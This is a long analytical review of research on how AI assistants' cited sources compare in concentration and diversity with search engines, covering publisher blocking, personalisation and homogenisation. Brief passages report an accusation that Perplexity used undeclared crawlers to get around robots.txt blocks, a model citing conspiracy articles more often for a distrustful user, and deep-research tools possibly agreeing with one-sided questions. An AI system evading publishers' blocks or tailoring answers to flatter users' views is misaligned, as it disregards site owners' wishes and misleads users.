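These figures don't compare the concentration of assistants' citations with that of people's existing reading within a country. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (Carragher, 2026) compared citations with total traffic to the same news outlets in 76 countries. In the median country, the HHI of citations ranged from 1.23 times that of traffic for Grok to 2.08 times for Gemini. The most-cited outlet was also the most-visited in only 21 countries.

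When Carragher grouped outlets by owner, the ratios fell but stayed above 1, ranging from 1.11 to 1.79. Some of the difference may be unavoidable, because an answer has room for only a few citations. The questions were in English and weighted towards the United States, which makes the figures for other countries less reliable.

In *Web search in Latin America*, Kerche, Hafner and colleagues (2026) compared assistants and search engines more directly by asking both the same questions. They wrote questions about 1,901 news events in nine countries and submitted them to four language models and three search engines. They asked in English and in the local language, with the user's location set to the event's country or to the United States. They measured concentration by how often answers to different questions drew on the same outlets.

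For English questions about events within one country, all four models drew on a narrower range of outlets than the search engines. In local languages, GPT-4o mini and Perplexity were narrower, Grok was broader, and the results for Claude were mixed. The models' ranges changed little with the language, while Google's changed a lot. With all countries pooled, Google's results were as diverse as if they had drawn equally on 124 outlets for English questions from the United States, and on 76.5 for local-language questions from the country concerned. An assistant can therefore look narrow in English and broad in Spanish because the search engine's range has changed.

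### Does blocking by publishers explain the concentration?

Many publishers don't want assistants to use their pages. They can say so in a file called robots.txt, which lists what crawlers, the programs that fetch web pages, may access. Zhou and colleagues found that 3,224 of their 8,082 sites had blocked at least one of the five assistants at some point by the end of 2025, not counting blocks that apply only to collecting training data. ChatGPT had been blocked by 2,613 sites and Perplexity by 2,331, compared with 484 for Claude and 271 for Grok.

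Newspapers made up a quarter of the sites studied but between 47% and 96% of the sites that blocked each assistant. Large and medium-sized sites were also much more likely to block assistants than small ones, so the sites that remain available are not a random selection.

After a site blocked Perplexity's crawler, its visits from Perplexity fell by 46–48% relative to sites that had not blocked it. An assistant may still get a blocked site's material from someone else. The BBC blocks Perplexity's crawlers but was still Perplexity's most-cited news brand in IPPR's test. Tobitt reports that Perplexity says it respects robots.txt but also works with third-party crawlers. The internet company Cloudflare has accused Perplexity of using undeclared crawlers to get around blocks.

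Blocking could make visits more concentrated by leaving fewer large sites to share them. To measure this effect, Zhou and colleagues calculated the HHI of 2022 search traffic among the sites that had not blocked each assistant. For Perplexity, this figure rose only modestly, while the HHI of its actual visits more than doubled. Most of the increase must therefore come from how Perplexity selects sources, what its users ask or which links they open.

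Zhou and colleagues also found that when the traffic-weighted share of similarly sized sites blocking Perplexity rose by 10 percentage points, a site's visits from Perplexity rose by about 52%. The effect was strongest among the largest fifth of sites and close to zero in the second-smallest fifth. They conclude that visits moved from large sites that blocked Perplexity to large sites that didn't.

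That conclusion is less certain than the drop in visits to the blocking sites. In the months when many large sites began blocking Perplexity, large sites may have gained visits from it faster than small ones for unrelated reasons. The statistical model removes changes common to all sites, but not those common only to large sites. Zhou and colleagues found that the effect disappeared when they randomly swapped the sites' characteristics. This doesn't rule out the other explanation, because the swap would also have removed any unrelated tendency for large sites to grow faster.

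IPPR's results suggest that when an outlet blocks an AI tool, another outlet may take its place with a similar share of citations. The BBC received 41% and 31% of news citations on the two tools that cited it. On the two that didn't cite the BBC, The Guardian received 37% and 27%. The Guardian has a licensing deal with OpenAI, which could help explain its position on ChatGPT, but not why it also came first on Google's Gemini.

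### Evidence that assistants cite a wide range of sites

Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, found that AI search was slightly less concentrated than traditional search. In the summer of 2025, they submitted 55,936 queries to six AI services and to Google and Bing. Most queries were trending topics or related questions that Google suggested. The Gini coefficient, which is higher when citations are more unequal, was between 0.76 and 0.86 for the AI services, compared with 0.87 for Google and 0.89 for Bing. Of all the domains, 37% appeared only in AI answers, 38% in both, and the rest only in search results.

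The 37% shows that AI services reach many sites that the two search engines don't show on their first page for the same queries. But it gives a domain that appeared once the same weight as Wikipedia, and it compares six AI services with only two search engines. Microsoft's Copilot alone supplied almost half of the AI citations.

The lower Gini coefficients are also weak evidence of breadth. Only Gemini and Grok differed significantly from both search engines, and they supplied the fewest citations of the six services. A smaller sample tends to lower the coefficient because the counts for the most-cited sites shrink, while no site on the list can have fewer than one citation. Zhang and colleagues suggest that low citation counts may have contributed to the lower coefficients. The results suggest that AI search is no more concentrated than traditional search, but they are weaker evidence that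 it is less concentrated.

Studies also disagree about whether AI search favours popular sites. In Zhang and colleagues' data, the median domain that Google returned was the 746th most popular on the web. ChatGPT's median was about the same, at 713, but the other AI services tended to cite less popular sites, with medians between 1,362 and 3,912. Only three of the six tended to cite less popular sites than Bing, whose median was 2,412.

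Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) found in *The Rise of AI Search* that Google's AI Overviews linked to the 1,000 most popular sites more often than its ordinary search results did, and to less popular sites less often. They ran 11,372 English queries in up to 243 countries during 2024 and 2025, producing 2.8 million sets of results.

In the paper's supplement, 23.3% of the domains in AI Overviews were outside the top million, compared with 21.2% in ordinary results. This contradicts the main comparison, in which AI Overviews cited fewer of the least popular sites. Both findings could be right if the supplement's percentages count each domain once, or cover a different set of searches from the main comparison, which averages over searches that had both kinds of result. The evidence for a shift towards the top 1,000 sites is therefore clearer than the evidence for a shift away from the least popular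 ones.

Aral and colleagues also report lower "response variety" in AI Overviews than in ordinary search. They used a language model to judge how much the parts of a single result differed in meaning. The parts were sentences or bullet points for an AI Overview, and the text snippets on the first page for ordinary search. This doesn't measure source diversity, because sentences written as one answer will usually resemble each other more than extracts from separate websites, even if the answer draws on just as many sources.

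### Why do the pooled findings conflict?

An assistant can cite many domains overall and still give most of its news citations to a few outlets. When asked about IPPR's findings, OpenAI said ChatGPT draws on "a broad range of publicly available sources", according to City AM's *BBC left out of ChatGPT AI news sources*. That could be true even though The Guardian received 27% of ChatGPT's news citations.

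Suppose an assistant and a search engine each provide 1,000 links, and each links to news outlets 100 times. That 10% share is close to the 9% of citations that went to news in Yang's data.

| | Assistant | Search engine |
|---|---|---|
| 900 links to other sites | 450 sites with two links each | 3 sites with 300 links each |
| 100 links to news outlets | One outlet with 60, one with 30 and ten with one each | 10 outlets with ten links each |
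| Different sites in total | 462 | 13 |
| HHI for all sites | 63 | 2,710 |
| HHI for news outlets only | 4,510 | 1,000 |

The assistant's sources are much less concentrated than the search engine's overall, but more than four times as concentrated for news. Because news makes up a tenth of the assistant's links, its HHI of 4,510 adds only 45 points to the assistant's overall HHI.

The studies of visits show a similar reversal. Search was more concentrated than ChatGPT in Shi and colleagues' data on all websites, but less concentrated than any assistant in Zhou and colleagues' data on news and media sites. These findings don't contradict each other, because they cover different sets of sites.

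Most of the other disagreements also involve studies that measured different things:

| Study | What it counts | Compared with | Concentration of assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Visits to news and media sites | Visits from search | Higher |
| IPPR, with Nielsen's HHIs | Citations to news brands | British news use in 2017 | Much higher |
| Carragher | Citations to news outlets, by country | All traffic to the same outlets | Higher in most countries |
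| Kerche and colleagues | News outlets that models retrieve or cite | First ten search results | Mostly higher for English questions, mixed for local languages |
| Zhang and colleagues | Citations to all domains | First page of search results | Slightly lower |
| Aral and colleagues | Popularity of all linked domains | First page of search results | More links to the top 1,000 sites |

Whether a study counts citations or visits can change which assistant looks most concentrated. Squaring the shares of the top 20 outlets in Yang's data gives an HHI of about 800 for OpenAI's news citations. The same calculation gives no more than about 125 for Google or Perplexity, even after allowing for the outlets below the top 20. In Zhou and colleagues' data, visits were more concentrated for Perplexity than for ChatGPT or the other three assistants. The studies' different dates and lists of sites could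 explain the discrepancy, but Perplexity's users could also be opening links to a few familiar sites and ignoring the rest.

The mix of questions matters just as much. The BBC received 31% of Perplexity's news citations in IPPR's test, but its bbc.com domain received 3.2% in Yang's data. IPPR asked about British news, whereas Yang's users came from many countries, and the outlets Perplexity cited most for them included Chinese and Russian ones. The worldwide total could look diverse even if users in each country got most of their news from two or three outlets. A study of whether a country's public debate is narrowing therefore needs figures for that country.

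Diversity within one answer and diversity across all answers can also move in opposite directions. The AI services that Zhang and colleagues studied cited an average of 3.4 domains per answer, compared with 7.3 on a page of search results, yet their citations were no more concentrated overall than the search results. This can happen if the few sites cited in each answer vary more from question to question than the sites in search results do.

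Comparing citations with search results probably makes search look more diverse than it is in practice. These comparisons usually give the tenth result the same weight as the first, although people click the first far more often. Comparisons based on visits avoid this problem but leave out whatever people learn from an answer without clicking.

Gini coefficients from different studies can't be compared directly. For ChatGPT's citations to all kinds of site, the coefficient was 0.85 in Zhang and colleagues' data, 0.648 in *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) and 0.684 in *Don't Measure Once* (2026), which covered four consumer markets. These differences may reflect the questions and the number of citations collected as much as any change in ChatGPT. Results can also change when the same question is asked again.

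The Gini coefficient can also be misleading within a single study. Yang found that Perplexity's news citations had a higher coefficient than Google's (0.77 compared with 0.69), even though its top 20 outlets had a smaller share of citations. Perplexity cited 1,430 news outlets and Google cited 881. Many of Perplexity's extra outlets appeared only once or twice, which widened the range of sources but made the distribution of citations more unequal. The top outlets' share of citations and the HHI are better measures of dominance by a few outlets.

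### How narrow is any one user's range?

Only Shi and colleagues measured concentration within individual households, and they counted visits rather than citations. The other studies did not follow individual users. Zhou and colleagues had monthly totals for each site. IPPR, Zhang and colleagues, Kerche and colleagues, and Aral and colleagues submitted prepared questions, so they had no users to compare. Yang analysed questions from real people but pooled their conversations.

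The number of sources in an answer doesn't show how many different sources a user sees across answers either. If someone asks 20 questions and the answers cite an average of about 3.4 domains each, that person could see anywhere from about four different domains to 68, depending on what they ask and how often the assistant cites the same sites.

Pooled shares also don't show how similar users' sources are. Reuters made up 22.8% of OpenAI's news citations, which could mean that every user got about that share from Reuters, or that a minority got only Reuters and the rest got none.

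## Can test questions show what different users receive?

In an audit, researchers submit prepared questions to an assistant. They have no users to compare, but they can imitate some differences between users, for instance by asking the same question twice, rewording it or sending it to another assistant. Two people may get different sources because of chance, their wording, location or device, the assistant they chose, the information it has about them, or the questions they asked. Audits can test most of these causes one at a time, but they can't show who asks which questions, which may matter more than all the other causes.

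### Chance

Assistants often cite different sources when someone asks exactly the same question twice. Researchers usually measure this with Jaccard overlap, the number of sources that appear in both lists divided by the number that appear in at least one. If one answer cites the BBC, Reuters and The Guardian, and another cites the BBC, Reuters, Sky News and the Financial Times, two of the five outlets appear in both, so the overlap is 0.4. Scores can look lower than people expect. Two lists of ten sources with five in common score 0.33, because together they contain 15 different sources.

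*Don't Measure Once* put eight questions from each of four Swiss consumer markets to ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Google's AI Mode up to ten times. Answers given within 24 hours of each other had an average overlap of 0.32 to 0.43, depending on the market. ChatGPT had the lowest average, at 0.23, and Gemini the highest, at 0.51. In separate daily tests, answers from consecutive days overlapped about as much, at 0.34 to 0.42, so most of the variation seems to come from chance rather than from changes to the web or the software.

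Answers to the same question also vary in the items they recommend or list. In *Ask Again*, Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026) asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity each of 200 questions 50 times from Germany and 50 times from the United States, collecting 60,000 answers. Two answers to the same question had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.60 in the items they listed, and 32% of the time they put a different item first.

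Chance variation raises collective diversity even if an assistant treats everyone alike. Suppose it cites one source per answer, picked at random from the same four for every user. If thousands of people each ask once, each person receives one source but the group receives four, so the between-user factor (beta) is 4. This is the same beta as for the four newspaper readers who had no sources in common. If the assistant always picked the same source, collective diversity would be 1.

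Differences due to chance fade as people ask more questions. In this example, average individual diversity is about 1.7 and beta is about 2.4 after two questions each. After 20 questions each, they are about 3.7 and 1.1. Differences due to personalisation would last, because each person would keep getting the sources chosen for them. One answer per person is therefore not enough to tell chance from personalisation.

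In an experiment by the marketing company SparkToro, 600 volunteers ran 12 identical prompts through ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI, according to Search Engine Land. Search Engine Journal's *AI Recommendations Change With Nearly Every Query* reports that, across 2,961 runs, ChatGPT and Google's AI had less than a 1-in-100 chance of giving the same list of brands twice. This is a strict test, since lists that differ by a single brand count as different. Some of the variation could also come from the volunteers' locations or accounts, which the figure doesn't separate from chance.

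### Wording, location and device

An audit has to compare the effect of any other cause with the variation that occurs when nothing changes. Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, did this for 100 Google queries. They ran each query twice at the same moment for every combination of device (mobile or desktop) and city (Austin, Texas, or Newark, New Jersey). They also ran the queries twice on Gemini, which did not take location or device into account. The table gives the average Jaccard overlap between the pages returned.

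| | Google Search | AI Overviews | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same device and city | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.46 |
| Different city | 0.76 | 0.64 | Not applicable |
| Different device | 0.69 | 0.55 | Not applicable |
| Different device and city | 0.67 | 0.55 | Not applicable |

The city made almost no difference. The device mattered more, partly because AI Overviews cited about one more page on mobile than on desktop. But even changing the device affected AI Overviews less than chance did. Repeating a query lowered the overlap from a perfect 1 to 0.66, and changing the device lowered it by a further 0.11.

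Comparing users in two American cities can't measure differences between countries. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues found that switching between Germany and the United States had little effect on the average question, but for about one question in six it clearly affected at least one assistant. An audit that tested only a few questions could easily miss these effects.

Grossman and colleagues also made trivial edits to 200 queries, such as changing "what is" to "what's" or "United States" to "U.S.", or adding a question mark. They measured the effect with rank-biased overlap, which also runs from 0 to 1 but gives more weight to agreement near the top of the lists. For AI Overviews, the overlap was 0.69 between two runs of an identical query and 0.49 between the original and edited queries. It fell from 0.86 to 0.74 for Google Search and hardly changed for Gemini, from 0.52 to 0.50. The identical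 queries came from a different sample, so the exact size of each drop is uncertain.

People word questions in very different ways, and some of the differences reflect their opinions. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) tested ten language models on ten political topics and found that the stance of the answers changed with the terminology and premises in the question. Two people with opposing views could therefore get different answers even if the assistant has no information about either of them. The study measured stance rather than sources, so it doesn't show whether the citations would differ too.

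### Choice of assistant

Answers differ much more by assistant than by the user's country. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues measured the similarity between answers using rank-biased overlap. It averaged 0.69 for answers from the same assistant and 0.51 for answers from different assistants, so changing assistant lowered similarity by 0.18 beyond the effect of chance. Changing country lowered it by at most 0.04. When the researchers asked for three folk sports from the Indian state of Karnataka, ChatGPT and Gemini named Kambala first every time, while Perplexity never listed it and always gave the same three other sports.

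Cited pages also differ between assistants. Grossman and colleagues found that Google Search, AI Overviews and Gemini had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.11 to 0.18 with one another, although Google runs all three. *Navigating the Shift* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared websites rather than pages, using 1,000 requests for rankings of consumer products and services. The overlap between an assistant's citations and Google's first ten results ranged from 4% for GPT-4o to 15% for Perplexity. Some of that gap may be chance, since the paper reports no comparison with repeated runs of the same assistant.

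Tannenbaum (2026), in *Scoring With the Engine*, found even less agreement between ChatGPT, Copilot, Google and Perplexity. On the ten questions for which all four gave citations, they together cited an average of 43.4 different pages per question. On average, this was 2.43 times as many as the assistant with the longest list cited. Across all 15 questions, the average Jaccard overlap between two assistants' citations was 0.008 for pages and 0.03 for websites. The same assistant's citations on consecutive days had overlaps of 0.33 and 0.37.

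The gap may be larger or smaller for other subjects. All the questions were about software for tracking how often brands appear in AI search, and Tannenbaum founded a company that sells such software. But differences in the length of the lists can't explain the gap. If each assistant had drawn its pages at random from all the pages the four cited for a question, the overlap would have averaged 0.13 across the ten questions instead of 0.007.

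The figure of 2.43 ignores how many people use each assistant, so it describes what is available from the four assistants rather than what a population encounters. Suppose four assistants each cite ten sources equally often and have no sources in common. If each answers a quarter of people's questions, the pool has 40 effective sources. If one answers 85% and the others 5% each, the pool has only 18 effective sources, although it still contains 40 different ones. Any estimate for a population therefore has to weight each assistant by its share of use. Grossman and colleagues make a similar point about Bing. Its results had less in common with Google Search than those of AI Overviews or Gemini did, but this mattered less because few people used Bing.

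Market shares are enough to estimate the pool, but not to estimate how much users differ. In the 85% example, if each user sticks to one assistant, individual diversity is 10 and beta is 1.8. If every user divides their questions among the four assistants in proportion to market share, individual diversity is 18 and beta is 1. The market shares and the audit results are identical in both cases.

### Personalisation and memory

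Many audits remove personalisation on purpose. *Sources of Truth* (2026), a study of answers about mental health, required annotators to log out and start a fresh session before each test. This makes results easier to compare but removes any difference that depends on the user's account.

Few studies have tested whether personalisation changes the sources people get. CJR's *Your Chatbot's Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (April 2026) reported that none had tested this directly for news. Two studies published since then have tested citations in answers to political questions, and their results at first appear to conflict.

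Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic five questions about the 2026 US midterm elections. For each question, every model could choose from the same ten search results. Hagar included either a one-sentence memory about the user or no memory, and ran each combination ten times, for 3,000 answers in total.

A memory that the user liked a particular publisher had the largest effect, raising the chance that this publisher was among the first three citations by 33 to 39 percentage points. For two of OpenAI's models, the chance rose from 24% to 78% when the publisher was right-leaning. A memory that the user was a Republican shifted the first three citations to the right by about as much as replacing one left-leaning source with a right-leaning one in one of every five answers. The shift for Democrats was smaller and not statistically significant.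 Memories about the user's occupation or a houseplant on their desk had no significant effect.

A memory that the user distrusted mainstream media and was developing a theory about the integrity of the election also shifted citations to the right. It made the models an average of 6.3 percentage points more likely to cite an article containing misinformation or a conspiracy theory. The increase came mainly from Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which cited such an article in 54% of answers with this memory and 24% without it. OpenAI's models never cited one.

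Mochizuki, Noguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes*, asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about the positions of 13 American and Japanese political parties, and collected 3,861 answers. They gave the models one of three user profiles: conservative, progressive, or neutral with no knowledge of politics. The mix of publisher types was nearly identical for all three.

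Both results can be right, because Mochizuki and colleagues grouped publishers into broad types. All news outlets were in the same category whatever their politics, so replacing The New York Times with Fox News would not have changed their result. Their questions also asked for a named party's position, so the user's preferences had less room to influence the response than they would with a question about whether fraud is likely to affect an election.

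It is unclear how large these effects are in commercial products. Hagar fixed the search results, but a real assistant could also use its memories to decide what to search for, which might increase the differences between users. On the other hand, real memories contain many details irrelevant to the question. To imitate them, an auditor would need to know what assistants have stored about people, which users may not know themselves. CJR describes a study of 2,050 ChatGPT memories from 80 people, which found that the system had created 96% of the memories without an explicit instruction.

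Personalisation can make the sources users receive more or less alike. Citations should diverge if the assistant's memories of users mention different publishers, but users would have more sources in common if most of those memories mention the same popular broadcaster.

There is more evidence that personalisation changes the answers themselves. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) found that ChatGPT adapted its answers to the political views it had inferred for the account's owner. In *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) had 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users put the same questions to their own accounts. They compared the results with answers to repeated requests through developers' programming interfaces, which have no memory of a user. The answers from users' accounts were more varied on all nine questions that asked for recommendations.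 On the question of which companies the user might like, Tesla appeared in 93% of answers from the programming interface but 35% of those from users' accounts.

Personalisation may not account for all of that difference, since a company's chat product can have different instructions and settings from its programming interface. Each user also asked each question only once, so lasting differences between users can't be separated from chance. When Wang and colleagues gave the models invented profiles to reproduce the variety across users, the responses tended to vary more than those from the real accounts. An audit with invented users could therefore overstate how much real users differ.

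A small check on Google gave a different result. Grossman and colleagues ran 100 queries from one author's signed-in browser and compared the AI Overviews with those they had collected automatically. The rank-biased overlap was 0.67, the same as between two automated collections. Two collections from the signed-in browser overlapped slightly more, at 0.73. This suggests that automated tests came close to what that author saw, but a single account can't show how much results vary between people.

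### Different people ask different questions

Even if an assistant ignored who was asking, people would get different sources because they ask about different things. Suppose it gives everyone who asks a certain question the same two sources, and no source appears for more than one question. If 20 people all ask the same 20 questions, each person receives 40 sources, the pool has 40, and beta is 1. If each person instead asks a different one of the 20 questions, each receives two sources, the pool still has 40, and beta is 20. An audit of the 20 questions would give the same result for both populations, with perfect overlap on every question and 40 sources in total.

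The mutual information between user and source, which is the base-2 logarithm of beta, shows what the audit is missing. If $U$ is the user, $S$ the source and $Q$ the request (the question as worded and the assistant that receives it), then

$$I(U;S) = I(U;Q) + I(U;S \mid Q) - I(U;Q \mid S)$$

The first term on the right measures how much people differ in what they ask. The second measures how much their sources differ when they make the same request, for example because of location or memory. The third subtracts differences in requests that don't affect the sources. If all 20 questions led to the same two websites, people could ask completely different things and still get identical sources.

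An audit can estimate the second term if its test accounts resemble real ones and it repeats each request often enough to allow for chance variation. It can't estimate the first without knowing who asks what. If the assistant doesn't take the user into account, though, an audit can set an upper limit on beta, because people's sources can't differ more than the sources for their requests do. Finding the same few websites behind every kind of question is therefore good evidence that users get similar sources. Finding very different sources for different questions isn't good evidence that users get different sources, because the same people may ask all of those questions.

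How well an audit shows what users receive also depends on which questions it includes and how often people ask them. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues found that differences between individual questions accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in how stable the answers were, while topic, assistant and country together accounted for less than 5%. Answers were also more stable for questions the researchers wrote themselves than for questions from two existing collections, one of which contained real ChatGPT conversations. A list written by researchers may therefore make users' sources look more alike than they are.

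Real conversations are also harder to reproduce than a list of separate questions. Tannenbaum notes that the last message in a conversation often leaves out conditions the user set earlier. For example, "which of those is cheapest?" can't be answered without the earlier messages.

The range of sources a person receives over several weeks depends on how often they use an assistant, whether they return to the same subjects and whether they also use other assistants. People's own records can show these habits, but test questions cannot, however often they are repeated. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), 300 people obtained their ChatGPT histories through their right of access under European data-protection law and donated them. The histories included their questions, the answers and the time of each message.

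## Does a wide range of sources mean a wide range of views?

Someone's complete ChatGPT history would show which sources the assistant cited to them, but not how many different views they encountered, because ten websites can share one opinion and a single newspaper can publish several. A change in source diversity therefore doesn't prove that the range of views people encounter has changed in the same direction.

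### How sources and views come apart

Many outlets publish the same agency reports, which media researchers have long seen as a cause of sameness in the news, according to *Global News Synchrony and Diversity During the Start of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2024). *AI-driven imitation can increase semantic diversity in news while omitting source information* (2025) compared Danish articles within topics and found this effect. Average text similarity (maximum 1) was 0.797 with articles that relied on the national agency, Ritzau, and 0.762 without them. Shared material is hard to spot because journalists reword it. *Rewrite the News* (2026) found 8,432 matching pairs of sentences between the Slovenian agency STA and foreign agencies, but most were paraphrases or summaries rather than copies.

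Conversely, a single outlet can carry opposing views. *Curation bubbles*, a page of reading notes on a study by Green and colleagues, gives the Wall Street Journal as an example. The newspaper looks moderate overall, but Republicans mostly shared its conservative editorials, while Democrats mostly shared reporting that was unfavourable to Republicans. Among users unlikely to be Democrats, 28% of sharing was right-leaning when judged by the outlet and 39.1% when judged by the individual story.

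AI can also give readers of the same article different information. In *How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom*, Yu, Chi and colleagues (2026) had language models rewrite 12 news articles for five audiences. The rewritten versions kept the main idea but only about 75% of the facts that the researchers considered essential. About a third of the essential facts in Gemini's versions for language learners and for specialists appeared in only one of the two.

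Finally, an assistant can merge many sources into one account. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested "deep research" tools, which search the web in several steps and write long reports with citations. An answer to a debate question counted as one-sided unless it contained statements both for and against. By this standard, 54.7% of GPT-5's answers were one-sided, as were 63.1% of YouChat's and 94.8% of Copilot's. The questions were worded to favour one side, so the tools may have been agreeing with the user rather than ignoring sources on the other side.

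Suppose someone asks an assistant whether their town should close its high street to cars, and the answer cites ten domains equally often. Six carry the same agency report that closures help shops. Another belongs to a campaign group that independently reached the same view, and the other three publish arguments against closure. The assistant recommends closure and uses those three only for the dates of past trials.

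| What we count | Shares | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Cited domains | Ten equal shares | 10 |
| Independent accounts | One with 60%, four with 10% each | 3.4 |
| Positions on the cited pages | 70% for, 30% against | 1.8 |
| Positions in the answer | 100% for | 1 |

An exact formula connects the first row to the third. If $S$ is the source and $V$ is the view,

$$H(V) = H(S) + H(V \mid S) - H(S \mid V)$$

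$H(V \mid S)$ is the uncertainty about the view that remains once we know the source. It is above zero when an outlet carries opposed opinions. $H(S \mid V)$ is the uncertainty about the source that remains once we know the view, and it grows when many outlets share a view. In the example, the entropy of the sources is 3.32 bits, $H(S \mid V)$ is 2.44 bits, and $H(V \mid S)$ is zero because each page has only one view, so the entropy of the views is 0.88 bits. The formula doesn't cover the step from the third row to the fourth, which depends on what the assistant does with the pages.

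### Similar answers from different sources

Li, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search*, measured both the sources and the text of AI answers. They translated 500 real English search queries into Chinese and submitted both versions to Google and Baidu, China's best-known search engine. Baidu gave AI answers to only 4% of the English queries, so they compared Google in English, Google in Chinese and Baidu in Chinese.

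| | Baidu, Chinese | Google, Chinese | Google, English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domains per answer | 15.0 | 18.6 | 16.7 |
| Different domains across all answers | 443 | 2,843 | 2,677 |
| Share of the most-cited domain | 27.1% | 6.6% | 5.5% |
| Gini coefficient | 0.895 | 0.500 | 0.462 |

Baidu cited almost as many domains per answer as Google but repeated the same ones across answers. Its three most-cited domains were all Baidu services. Li and colleagues counted these separately, so grouping domains by owner would make Baidu's citations look even more concentrated.

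To compare the answers, the researchers used a language model to turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then calculated the cosine similarity between embeddings for the 331 queries that all three combinations had answered.

| Pair | Jaccard overlap of all cited domains | Median similarity of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu Chinese and Google Chinese | 0.032 | 0.813 |
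| Google Chinese and Google English | 0.034 | 0.791 |
| Baidu Chinese and Google English | 0.008 | 0.701 |

Baidu and Google in Chinese gave the most similar answers, although Baidu's sources were far more concentrated. Concentration of sources is therefore a poor guide to how much answers differ in content.

The contrast between low overlap and high similarity is less striking than it looks. Baidu cited so few domains that its overlap with Google in Chinese could not have exceeded 0.16, even if Google had cited all of them. Google cited 103 of Baidu's 443 domains, or 23%. Li and colleagues also warn that they calculated overlap from complete lists of domains but similarity from one query at a time. The figures therefore can't show whether queries with more sources in common received more similar answers.

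Most of the queries were also factual, such as where the Amur leopard lives, so correct answers should be similar whatever their sources. Opinions on a disputed question might differ much more.

### Better stories that resemble each other

Studies of AI-assisted writing measure what people produce rather than what they encounter. The best-known is a 2024 experiment by Doshi and Hauser. According to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), raters found stories written with AI help more creative and enjoyable, but the stories were more similar to each other. The review calls this a social dilemma because each writer benefits from AI while the stories as a group become less novel.

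The individual result in that experiment is about quality, not diversity. If each person writes one story and we treat it as a single item, individual diversity is always 1. Collective diversity then equals the between-user factor (beta), so it falls whenever writers converge. The experiment can't show whether AI would widen or narrow the range of one person's stories over a career.

Other experiments have also found a loss of collective diversity. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025) pooled six of them, with 1,017 participants, and found that AI help reduced the diversity of ideas by 0.86 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.40 to 1.33). Without one extreme result, the reduction was 0.66. However, *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) points out that such studies have covered only a few fixed combinations of AI systems, tasks and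 users. Giving the AI varied personas can offset the effect, according to *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025).

Using two assistants may also help. Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026), in *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, analysed short argumentative and creative essays by 247 people. Some wrote alone, some used either Claude or ChatGPT, and some used both, with each assistant giving a different kind of feedback. A language model extracted three to five key points from each essay, and the researchers measured how similar these points were across writers.

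| | No assistant | One assistant | Two assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement in quality (on a five-point scale) | – | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| Average similarity of key points | 0.735 | 0.748 | 0.737 |

One assistant made writers' ideas significantly more similar, but only by 0.013. With two assistants, similarity was almost the same as with none. The evidence that two assistants preserved more diversity than one is weaker, because that difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.065). It is also unclear whether the second model or the different kinds of feedback would explain the difference.

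The one-assistant group was itself divided between Claude and ChatGPT. If everyone had used the same model, their ideas might have converged more.

### When an AI agent chooses for people

In *The Basic B**** Effect*, Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025) studied AI agents that choose on people's behalf, and measured individual diversity directly. Their first study used data from 1,000 American Facebook users. For each user, an AI model made 50 choices between pairs of pages the user already followed, and the researchers compared these with random picks from the same pairs. They gave a personalised agent a profile of the user and ten other pages the user followed, and gave a generic agent no information about the user.

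In the second study, 348 people chose 10 to 15 films, books or podcasts from lists of 150. The agents chose from the same lists, and the personalised agent had a summary of the person's ChatGPT history.

"Distinctiveness" means choosing less popular items. Topical diversity is based on the entropy of a person's choices across categories. In the first study, psychological diversity measures how much followers' personalities differ between the chosen pages. In the second, it measures how much the items' embeddings differ. The table shows changes, measured in standard deviations, relative to the random picks in the first study and people's own choices in the second.

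| | Generic agent, Facebook | Personalised agent, Facebook | Generic agent, films, books and podcasts | Personalised agent, films, books and podcasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinctiveness | −0.21 | −0.08 | −2.20 | +0.74 |
| Topical diversity | −0.21 | −0.31 | +0.29 | No clear change |
| Psychological diversity | +0.12 | −0.09 | +0.29 | −0.18 |

In the second study, the generic agent gave each person a broader selection, but the items were much more popular. Since it had no information about the person, it presumably gave everyone similar lists, like the assistant that gives all four newspaper readers the same two papers. The personalised agent chose less popular items but, on one of the two measures, narrowed people's selections.

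Distinctiveness differs from beta. If every agent chose the same obscure Facebook page, the users' choices would be identical, but each user would still score as distinctive because few people had followed that page before. Matz and colleagues don't report the diversity of everyone's pooled choices, so their results can't confirm that collective diversity fell.

The researchers tested whether personalised agents preserved individual differences. With most versions of the agent, people who made unusual or varied choices were no more likely than others to get unusual or varied choices from it. They were more likely to if the agent had seen their actual choices of the same kind of item, especially if it selected the whole list at once. An agent can therefore keep a population's choices varied on average while giving adventurous people conventional choices and conventional people adventurous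 ones.

### Varied methods, uniform conclusions

A study of data analysis gives some evidence against homogenisation. In an earlier project, 73 teams of researchers had used the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) gave this task to Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex 20 times each, and compared the results with those of 20 of the human teams.

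| | Human teams | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical models fitted | 342 | 1,058 | 359 |
| Median similarity between two statistical models | About 0.45 | About 0.45 | 0.70 |
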